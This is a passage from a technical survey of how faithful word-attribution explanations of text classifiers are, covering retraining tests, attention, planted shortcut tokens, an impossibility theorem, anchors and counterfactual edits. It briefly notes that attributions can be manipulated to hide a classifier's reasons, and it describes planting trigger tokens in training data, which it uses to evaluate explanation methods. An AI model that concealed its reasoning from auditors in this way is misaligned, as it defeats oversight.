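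They also consider whether the eight measures might express competing ideas of what faithfulness is, and reject this because all eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs. This part of the argument is weaker than the part about claims, because their framework admits only measures that judge explanations by outputs, so the measures were bound to share that standard. They mention a different idea, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, but none of the eight measures tests for that.

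Shanklin and colleagues advise choosing a measure on the basis of the setting, which includes the form of the explanation, what it explains, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. A developer at the bank who wants to know which words are enough by themselves to trigger the complaint label has a reason to use sufficiency. A customer whose message went to the wrong queue may want to know which word made the difference, and comprehensiveness is closer to measuring that. The setting will not always settle the choice. In their example, the notices that tell Americans why a lender refused them credit, the setting supported some choices and left others open.

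### Texts unlike the training data

All of these measures rely on the classifier's output for altered inputs, and deleting words produces texts that nobody would send to a bank. The invented classifier gave the fragment "not only" a probability of 0.55. If it was trained on complete messages, that number may reflect the strangeness of the fragment as much as the loss of "terrible". The comprehensiveness of 0.40 would then be partly an artefact.

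Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can be in image classification. Their network labelled 76.68% of intact images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task therefore remained in the damaged images, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

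*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tests text classifiers on inputs in which a mask token replaces every word. The best a classifier can do on these inputs is guess the most common label, but classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that. The masks, which carry no information about the text, were pushing them towards wrong labels.

Changing how words are deleted does not remove the difficulty. Replacing a word with a placeholder makes the text as unnatural as leaving a gap does. A language model can fill the gap so that the text reads naturally, but it may well restore the deleted evidence, for example by writing "awful" in the blank after "not only".

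The fragments also affect the explanations themselves. Single-word removal, LIME and SHAP all compute their scores from incomplete texts, and Sarpong and Commey list unrealistic inputs as a common cause of attribution failure. A method and a measure that use the same fragments can share the same error. The explanation then scores well because both depend on how the classifier behaves on texts it will never receive in use.

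### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' answer is to retrain the classifier after the deletion. They call the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Applied to the bank's classifier, it would work as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every message in the training and test sets.
2. Delete the top 10% of words from each message.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the shortened training messages and measure its accuracy on the shortened test messages.
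4. Repeat with larger shares of the words, up to 90%, and with several training runs for each share.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen words.

If an attribution method finds the informative words, deleting them should lower accuracy faster than deleting random words. Because the new classifier has been trained on shortened texts, a fall in accuracy suggests that information is missing, not that the texts differ from its training data.

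Hooker and colleagues showed the advantage of retraining in a small experiment. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, which made the worst ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

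But ROAR tests a different classifier from the one that made the decisions. Suppose the original relied on "terrible". With that word removed from every training message, the new classifier may learn to rely on "awful" or "disgraceful" instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then suggest that "terrible" had been unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and recommend looking for a sudden drop as more features are removed.

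Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the procedure to text and made it recursive. They mask some of the tokens rated as important, retrain the model, and repeat the process with the retrained model, so that words it relies on in place of the masked ones can be masked too. They plot performance against the share of masked tokens and compare the curve with the one for random masking. Across eight datasets and two types of model, they found that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. A good result on film reviews therefore gives little assurance that a method will be faithful on customer complaints to a bank.

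ROAR also yields one curve for a method over a whole dataset, so a clerk cannot use it to check whether the highlights on the message in front of her are faithful. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do apply to single explanations. ROAR also takes a lot of work, and Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 modified image datasets to use it. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their framework because it changes the model as well as the input.

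Retraining does not make the measure safe from manipulation either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished attribution maps for images without using the model or the data. This processing cannot add information about the classifier, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. They attribute the improvement to a bias towards blurry maps. They tested only images, and it is unclear how far the bias carries over to text, where the nearest equivalent of blurring would be to spread a word's score over its neighbours.

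### Classifiers trained to accept deletions

Another approach is to train the classifier so that incomplete texts are normal inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* proposes masked fine-tuning, in which the training data include both intact texts and texts with randomly masked tokens. Researchers can then test faithfulness on the same classifier that makes the decisions, without retraining it for each explanation method.

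Accuracy on intact texts did not fall, and on some tasks it improved. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two of the tasks. With every token masked, the classifiers did about as well as guessing the most common label, as they should. There is no equivalent check for partly masked texts, because nobody knows how well a classifier should do on a message missing four of its ten words. It is therefore hard to show that the classifier treats such messages as normal.

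Some newer language models, such as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, are trained on masked text throughout. Each token is masked with a probability that varies between 0 and 1, and the model learns to restore the originals. Its developers, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), say in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this training gives the model a learned representation of "no information at this position" and makes deletions part of its normal input. They also report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

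These proposals help only people who control the model's training. A bank could apply masked fine-tuning to its own BERT-style classifier, but not to a hosted model. The proposals also don't settle which measure to use. If the complaint classifier had learned from thousands of fragments and still returned the same five probabilities, "terrible" would rank best on sufficiency and "only" on comprehensiveness.

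### Explanations built to maximise the measure

A test of faithfulness has no hidden answers, unlike a test of accuracy, in which the correct labels are hidden from the classifier. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the text, the classifier and the explanation. The software that produces explanations already has the text and the classifier, so it can try out explanations and keep the one that scores best.

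Zhou and Shah (2023), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call a measure solvable when one can search for the explanation that maximises it. Some measures need no search. If the measure is how closely an explanation's scores follow the effect of deleting each word separately, removing one word at a time is the best possible method, because its scores are those effects. Yeh and colleagues' results about infidelity are of the same kind. One can also turn any method into a measure by scoring other explanations by their distance from its output, and that method will then always rank first.

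Zhou and Shah search for the ranking of words that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every number of deleted or kept words. A 19-word sentence, the average length in their film-review data, has about 120 quadrillion possible rankings, so they use a shortcut called beam search. It tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 most promising candidates, tries every remaining word in second place, and continues until the ranking is complete. The resulting explanations averaged 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency. LIME, the best of the established methods they tried, scored 0.682 and 0.033 and took slightly longer. If these two measures represent the quality of an explanation, there is little reason to use any method other than beam search.

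The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this by testing the search on four other measures. It did best on one and competitively on two. On the fourth, random explanations came first, which led Zhou and Shah to conclude that the measure itself was flawed. They also shuffled the rankings slightly, and the search's results declined only a little faster than those of other methods. But these checks also rely on deleting words, so an explanation that exploits the classifier's odd reactions to texts with missing words could pass them all.

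Zhou and Shah also tested the search on a classifier whose reasons they knew. They assigned random labels to the reviews, planted words that gave the labels away, and trained the classifier on the result. The search always found the planted words when they were single additions such as "awful" or "brilliant". When the clue was a pattern of small substitutions, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other, it ranked 60% of the relevant words correctly, compared with 65% for SHAP. So optimising for the measures recovered the classifier's reasons in some cases, but not reliably. Such tests cover only the kinds of clue that researchers know how to plant.

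Zhou and Shah propose judging explanations by "demonstrable utility", meaning that people who have the explanation should do measurably better at some practical task than people who do not. This would avoid the problem of solvable measures but would not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's false heat-map would pass the test because it would help the clerk catch errors.

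## Why word scores can misstate the classifier's reasoning

An attribution can misstate a classifier's reasoning in three ways. Suppose the bank's classifier labels a message a complaint only if it contains both "charged" and "twice". An attribution could give its highest scores to the wrong words, such as "transfer" and "Tuesday". It could also give them to "charged" and "twice" without showing that the classifier requires both. And even if a score correctly measures how "twice" affects the classification of this message, it may not predict the label if the customer rewords the message.

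### The debate over attention

In 2019 researchers argued about whether attention weights show which words mattered to a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined LSTMs, networks that read a text in order and were common before BERT. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

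Jain and Wallace found little agreement between attention and gradients in an LSTM. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.37 for long film reviews and about 0.1 for posts from sports newsgroups. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it averaged at least 0.65 on all seven text-classification datasets. They suspect the difference arises because an LSTM mixes words together. When it assigns attention to the word "waste", the vector at that position also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight there need not mean that "waste" itself mattered.

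Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, the LSTM's attention was mainly on "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was", and the probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. When they searched other texts for weights as different as possible from the originals, they found many cases in every dataset where the output barely changed. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, in which a few telltale words determine the label. Moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

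Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. A classifier learns to compute attention as part of its overall training, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights directly, one text at a time. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, and alternatives are to be expected. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

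They devised a stricter test, in which they trained entire models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one such model was as accurate as the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. So alternatives exist, though they are less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found.

The alternative weights were also less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave several sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy suited to uneven labels) was 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it had learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different attention weights. The LSTM's attention weights therefore contained some information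 about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found some of the datasets unsuitable for the debate over whether attention explains a model's decisions, because the model performed about as well without learned attention weights. On one set of news articles, forcing the LSTM to weight all words equally lowered its F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and agreed that researchers should hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They defended it as one of several plausible explanations, and as partly informative about the model. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why a developer who wants faithful word scores would take them from attention when other methods exist for that purpose. These LSTM experiments are now dated, and their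 numbers do not carry over to BERT-style models, which have many layers of attention.

### Disagreement between methods

Methods designed to score words also disagree with each other. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four of them to a BERT classifier's decision about one sentence from a film review. Gradient size gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated actors' names with good reviews could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

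Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues called this the "disagreement problem".

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may be measuring different things, as they were for "bad" in "not bad". To find out which methods pick out the wrong words, researchers need texts for which they already know the right words.

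### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues created such texts by teaching classifiers a shortcut, a simple rule that gives away the label. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Invent tokens that occur nowhere in the data, and a rule that links them to the labels.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to the rule. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
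3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on texts in which only the rule predicts the label. If the first classifier is right almost every time and the second only half the time, the first must be using the planted tokens.

The classifiers passed this check. Those trained on the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, and the others were 50% accurate. Bastings and colleagues could then count how many of the planted tokens each attribution method ranked at the top. They used three shortcut rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if a certain other token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

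The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method found in short film reviews. For the rules with two tokens, a token counts as found only if the method ranks it in the top two.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
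| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients (placeholder baseline) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME (3,000 copies) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient times input always found the single token in the LSTM but missed it in 71% of the texts in BERT, even though BERT's label depended on nothing else. A developer who relied on it would usually have seen an innocent word at the top of the list. (The method was still well above chance, because a random ranking of a 20-word review would put the right token first about 5% of the time.)

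Scoring words by the size of their gradients was the worst method on the LSTM's two-token rules and the best on BERT, so a method that does well on one type of model may do badly on another. Bastings and colleagues think BERT's gradients may be less noisy because its layers pass information on directly as well as transforming it.

Small choices also mattered. Integrated gradients found the single token for BERT 29% of the time with a baseline of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues had suggested for text, and 71% of the time with a placeholder baseline. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 made no difference. Averaging the numbers in a token's gradient, instead of measuring the gradient's overall size, reduced the success rate from 99% to about 42%.

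These results are also the best evidence in favour of attributions. For BERT, the size of the gradient found at least 96% of the planted tokens in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. It found 87% in the remaining one, which combined long film reviews with the token-in-context rule. This measure is never negative, and other researchers had called it unsuitable for that reason, but a developer looking for a suspicious word does not need the sign. Jacovi and Goldberg had hoped for this kind of result, a method faithful enough for a narrow question.

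This evidence is limited because each number comes from one training run and because the planted tokens, unlike natural clues, never appeared in ordinary text and predicted the label perfectly. The test also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the shortcut, but Sarpong and Commey note that a manipulator can produce almost any attribution while barely changing the prediction.

### Two tests from 2026

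Two studies from October 2026 checked attributions against other evidence. They extend the older results rather than replicating them, because neither used planted words in a BERT-style classifier.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored features inside a language model instead of words. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained a small neural network to predict a film review's sentiment from 116 of these features, and explained its predictions with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. They then altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next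 word.

The three methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If this holds elsewhere, a developer cannot confirm an attribution by checking that a related method gives a similar one.

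SHAP explained the small network, however, while Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects in GPT-2. The low correlations could therefore mean either that the scores are unfaithful to the small network or that the network relied on different features from those that drive GPT-2's choice of words. GPT-2 Small also has only 124 million parameters and dates from 2019, so the results may not apply to current language models.

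Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the affected features, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it scored 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of which stands out. Word scores also cannot highlight a word that is absent, as when the bank's classifier sends a message to the general queue because it contains no angry words.

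In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) asked whether training a classifier to be fairer changes how faithful its explanations are. They used LegalBERT, a BERT model for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had been accused of violating. To weaken stereotypes, they added a penalty during training that pushed apart the model's representations of words with opposite connotations, such as warmth and coldness.

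The penalty did not make the predictions fairer, and it left accuracy roughly unchanged. But it made SHAP's explanations less faithful as measured by sufficiency, for which lower is better. When the researchers kept only the top 5% of tokens, sufficiency worsened from 0.128 to 0.170. It worsened in all five training runs, and it also worsened for integrated gradients. Pairing the words at random had a similar effect, so the stereotypes were not the cause.

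A faithfulness result may therefore no longer hold after a developer retrains the classifier, even if accuracy does not noticeably change. El Kacemi and colleagues also warn auditors not to treat a change in explanations as a sign of a change in fairness. They contrast their result with a study by Brandl and colleagues on the same court, in which other fairness methods hardly affected sufficiency.

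The penalty may have changed how the model reacts to mask tokens rather than how it reasons, because the sufficiency test replaces at least 90% of each text with masks. For the unmodified classifier, keeping the top 10% of tokens gave almost the same sufficiency as keeping the top 1% (0.128 and 0.129), although the extra tokens should have helped. The SHAP scores were also rough, because El Kacemi and colleagues used only 128 altered copies to estimate scores for up to 512 tokens.

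### The right words without their relation

Even an attribution that finds the right words leaves out how the classifier combines them. Suppose that one invented complaint classifier requires both "charged" and "twice", while another needs only one of them:

| Words present | Classifier that needs both | Classifier that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "charged" only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
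| "twice" only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For a message with both words, Shapley values give each word a score of 0.4 under both classifiers. Each score is the probability the word adds, averaged over the two orders in which the words can be added. The second word adds the whole 0.8 in the classifier that needs both words, and the first word adds it in the classifier that needs either, so the averages are the same even though the rules are quite different. If the customer leaves out "twice", the probability falls to 0.1 in the classifier that needs both words but stays at 0.9 in the other.

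Removing one word at a time distinguishes the two rules, but it oddly gives both words a score of 0 for the classifier that needs only one of them. Each word is enough without the other, so removing just one doesn't change the decision, and a reader could conclude that neither mattered.

The planted shortcuts show the same gap in trained classifiers. When the label depends on which of two tokens comes first, the size of the gradient identifies both tokens in BERT every time. But the highlights mark the same two tokens in texts with opposite labels and don't show that the order matters. So a perfect result in this test means only that the method found the tokens the rule depends on.

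Real classifiers learn such rules too. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a phrase such as "3 out of 10". The number 3 doesn't indicate a bad review by itself, or if the "10" is in a different paragraph. A reader who sees the four tokens highlighted side by side will probably guess the rule, but even a simple rule about position would be hard to spot among a dozen highlights scattered over a long text. Bastings and colleagues conclude that word scores alone can hardly ever fully explain a deep network's prediction.

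### Scores that do not carry over to a changed text

Readers may also use highlights to predict how the classifier would treat other texts. If low-scoring words are unimportant, a reader might expect the prediction to stay the same without them. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure called input reduction. They removed the lowest-scoring word, recomputed the scores for the remaining words, and repeated this as long as the prediction stayed the same. The words left at the end should be the ones that matter most.

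The shortened texts were usually nonsense. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence described a "well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", and the model classified "Two man is dancing on the street" as a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. Input reduction shortened the second sentence to "dancing". The model still predicted a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706, although the couple in the first sentence are dancing.

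On this task the second sentences shrank to an average of 1.5 words. Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers either the original or the reduced versions of examples the model had labelled correctly. When the second sentence followed from the first, the workers' accuracy fell from 76% to 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. For contradictions it fell only from 76% to 61%, and for the third label it hardly changed. The workers had no clear preference between the reduced sentences and sentences with random words removed. Questions about paragraphs and about images gave similar results.

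Feng and colleagues mostly blame the models rather than the word scores. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named a different practice site for each team. The name "Broncos" had the lowest score in the question. When the researchers removed it, the question no longer identified the team, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. The low score therefore faithfully showed that the model was not using the team's name.

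A different example shows that the scores for one text can be useless as a guide to the same text with one word removed. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step. After Feng and colleagues removed one low-scoring word, it became the least important. Both sets of scores came from the same method, and each may have been correct for its own text.

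Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for high confidence on normal sentences but never trains it to have low confidence on fragments. They fine-tuned their models to have low confidence on the reduced inputs, and accuracy stayed about the same. The length of the reduced second sentences rose from 1.5 words to 2.2, and that of the reduced questions about paragraphs from 2.3 words to 5.0. This is an improvement, but two words are still rarely enough to justify a label.

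These results all come from models from 2018. A bank can also reasonably object that no customer will send it the single word "dancing", and such extreme fragments are as unlike the training data as the altered texts in tests of faithfulness. The objection is weaker for "advertisement", because customers do write messages that differ by one or two words, and some will rewrite theirs after seeing which words the classifier relied on.

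### The impossibility theorem

The examples so far might reflect badly trained models or badly chosen methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attributions cannot be relied on to predict a classifier's behaviour on a changed input, however carefully anyone computes them. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

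- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the input and its output for the baseline (or its average output, if there are many baselines).
- A method is linear if, whenever the classifier just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have got if its function were the whole classifier.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Removing one word at a time is not complete, as the example of "not bad" showed.

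Two more invented complaint classifiers show where the difficulty comes from. Both take account of exclamation marks, separately from everything else in the message:

| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady classifier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Peaked classifier | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A customer's message has three exclamation marks, and the baseline has none. Because the marks act separately from the words, linearity lets us score them on their own. Completeness then requires their score to equal the probability of a complaint with three marks minus the probability with none, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both classifiers. The positive score might lead the customer to expect that a fourth mark would make the message look more like a complaint. A fourth mark would raise the probability to 0.9 under the steady classifier but lower it to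 0.7 under the peaked one. No complete and linear method can show this difference, because the score depends only on the outputs for three marks and for none.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, there are infinitely many pairs of models, one behaving in each way, that have the same scores. Models with different scores can also behave identically near the input. A positive score therefore does not generally mean that increasing a feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials whose researchers had inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria did not affect patients' survival.

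They state the result as a statistical test. A user looks only at the scores and decides between two possible behaviors of the classifier, for example "rising" and "falling". The test's specificity is its probability of accepting "rising" when that is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of rejecting "rising" when "falling" is true. Both are worst cases over all the models the user considers possible. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects "rising" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, for a total of 1. If the scoring method is complete and linear, no way of using the scores can guarantee a higher total.

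The theorem assumes that the feature can vary within a range around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside this range. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the range with many kinds of behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption. Scores for linear models remain reliable because these models lack that flexibility.

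Words do not fit the first assumption neatly, because the proof is for features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say it can be extended to features with more than a few separate values, such as a count of exclamation marks. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem does not cover it. Even so, the classifier that needs both words and the one that needs either word show that classifiers can behave differently and still have equal Shapley values. Integrated gradients work on embeddings, which are continuous, but a customer can only swap one word for another, not change an embedding slightly.

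The guarantee concerns the worst case, and a bank's classifier, trained on real messages, may behave nothing like the models in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the methods make frequent errors on average over a set of simple polynomial models, and they report failures on eight standard datasets. Those datasets consist of tables and images, so it is still unknown how often the scores mislead people about real text classifiers.

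The theorem shows that SHAP, which satisfies completeness and linearity, cannot guarantee correct answers about changed inputs. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between requirements, showing that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof requires only that models of similar quality can rely on different features. Words that tend to occur together, such as "charged" and "twice", would be an obvious place to look for this conflict in text.

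### Asking a narrower question

Despite the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, the gradient is reliable for very small changes to the input, because it measures only the effect of such changes. For larger changes, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the classifier many times to find out. In the exclamation mark example, running it on the message with two marks and with four would answer the question. They report that this approach can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

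Attributions can still help a developer decide which words to test. A developer at the bank can't test every word in the vocabulary in every combination, but she can compute the size of the gradient for a few hundred messages and see which words repeatedly score high. If "nobody" is one of them, she can delete it from the messages that contain it, or replace it with "no one", then rerun the classifier and count how often the label changes. The reruns test how the classifier uses the word, so the scores only have to include the right word among those worth testing, which the size of the gradient did reliably for planted tokens in BERT.

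## Explanations by rule, counterfactual and written reason

Shapley values could not distinguish a complaint classifier that needs both "charged" and "twice" from one that needs just either one. Rules and counterfactuals can, because they describe what the classifier does with particular combinations of words. A written reason can also name such a combination, or a word missing from the text.

### Anchors

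An anchor is a set of words from a text that, when present, keeps the classifier's label with at least a stated probability. Ribeiro and colleagues, who had devised LIME, introduced the method in 2018. It rates a set of words A with two numbers:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z contains A)

coverage(A) = P(z contains A)

An anchor is a set of words from the original text. Its precision is how often randomly drawn texts that contain those words get the same label as the original, and its coverage is how often randomly drawn texts contain them. The user sets a minimum precision, say 0.95, and the method looks for the anchor with the highest coverage among those that meet the minimum. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of anchors for text, gives an example of a four-word anchor with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

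Suppose a customer writes "charged twice yesterday", and the software makes altered copies of the message by deleting each word outside the anchor with probability one half.

| Words always kept | Precision, classifier that needs both | Precision, classifier that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "yesterday" | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "charged" | 0.50 | 1 |
| "twice" | 0.50 | 1 |
| "charged" and "twice" | 1 | 1 |

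The first classifier's anchor is the pair of words. For the second classifier, either word is enough. If "charged" occurs in 8% of the bank's messages and "twice" in 3%, the method returns "charged".

A 30-word message has over a billion possible anchors, so the software can't try them all. Madsen and colleagues describe a search that builds anchors from the bottom up in their survey of post-hoc methods. It estimates the precision of each word alone from altered copies of the message and keeps the best few candidates. It then adds one more word to each and repeats until an anchor is very likely to have reached the required precision.

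Long texts require many more runs of the classifier. If the search tests every candidate on 100 copies and keeps one candidate per round, finding a four-word anchor takes 11,400 runs for a 30-word message and 199,400 for a 500-word letter. At one second per call to a hosted model, the letter would take about 55 hours. Dropping weak candidates early saves runs, but each extra word in the text still adds a candidate to every round.

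The search can also miss a short anchor. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad" or neither. For the review "not bad at all", keeping any single word gives a precision of 0.5, so precision gives no basis for choosing "not" over "at". Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, point out that for some classifiers two features are enough on average, but the search returns nearly all the features. Their algorithm avoids this for most inputs, but the guarantee assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, which is not true of words. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, review proofs that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can reliably find an anchor close to the smallest in size, even for decision trees.

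*A Sea of Words* shows that repetition can cause a different error, in which an anchor omits a word because it occurs too often in the text. If "terrible" appears five times and the software deletes each occurrence separately, at least one survives in 97% of the copies. A classifier that depends only on "terrible" would then keep its label 97% of the time even with no anchor, so the search would not add the word to the anchor.

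An anchor supports a narrow claim about sufficiency. When the software deleted other words from this message and left "charged" and "twice" in place, the label almost always stayed the same. This does not establish that the words were necessary. Nor does it cover a new message such as "I was not charged twice after all", since the copies only ever lost words and never gained any. To find out how the rule does on real messages, the bank can collect those that contain both words and count their labels. (Rule sets that describe a whole model are a separate matter, covered under explanations for thousands of decisions.)

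### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit is the smallest change to a text that would change its label. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write it as

x′ = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures the distance between two texts. For the invented message "not only terrible", deleting "only" is such an edit, but deleting "terrible" is not, because the label stays the same.

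The two "charged twice" classifiers have opposite anchors and counterfactuals:

| | Classifier that needs both | Classifier that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest anchor | "charged" and "twice" | "charged", or "twice" |
| Smallest deletion that changes the label | "charged", or "twice" | "charged" and "twice" |

According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), algorithms usually find counterfactual edits by changing keywords, such as "terrible" to "great", and running the classifier after each change. A language model can also rewrite the text, and running the classifier on the new version shows whether the label has changed. If there are more than two labels, the user has to choose which one to aim for.

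One text usually has many counterfactuals. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 30-word message has almost 900,000 possible single-word replacements. If d counts changed words, all the replacements that change the label are equally small. A different measure of distance, such as similarity of meaning, would rank them differently. So a customer who learns that her message would have gone elsewhere without the word "nobody" has learned one of what may be hundreds of ways to change the outcome.

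A fluent edit can change more words than it needs to in order to change the label. Sample prompts from Kalyvas and colleagues include two edits of the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The first, "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising," sounds natural but makes seven word changes, and a reader cannot tell from the new label which of them mattered. The second ends with "managed to engage the audience" and makes only three. Kalyvas and colleagues measure closeness as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text. Counted in words, the first edit scores 0.36 and the second 0.73. In the experiments, the edits generally stayed close to the original. When an edit changes too much, a developer can undo the changes one at a time and keep only those the new label depends on.

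The smallest edit that changes the label may be unnatural or seem irrelevant. If replacing "the" with "a" changes the label, the edit is a valid counterfactual and a useful warning to the developer, but it doesn't give a customer a sensible reason for the decision.

A counterfactual is the easiest of these explanations to verify, since running the classifier once on the edited text shows whether the label changes. A search can show that the edit is the smallest possible only if it has tried every smaller one. The new label also doesn't show that the changed words were the only reason for the original label. The section on the law covers whether a counterfactual gives the person affected by a decision an adequate legal remedy.

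### Reasons written by the model that gives the label

A large language model used as a classifier can also write a reason for its label. The reason can mention things that highlights cannot show, such as a missing word or the order of two events. But the model generates the reason separately from the label, and ordinary training does not force the two to be consistent.

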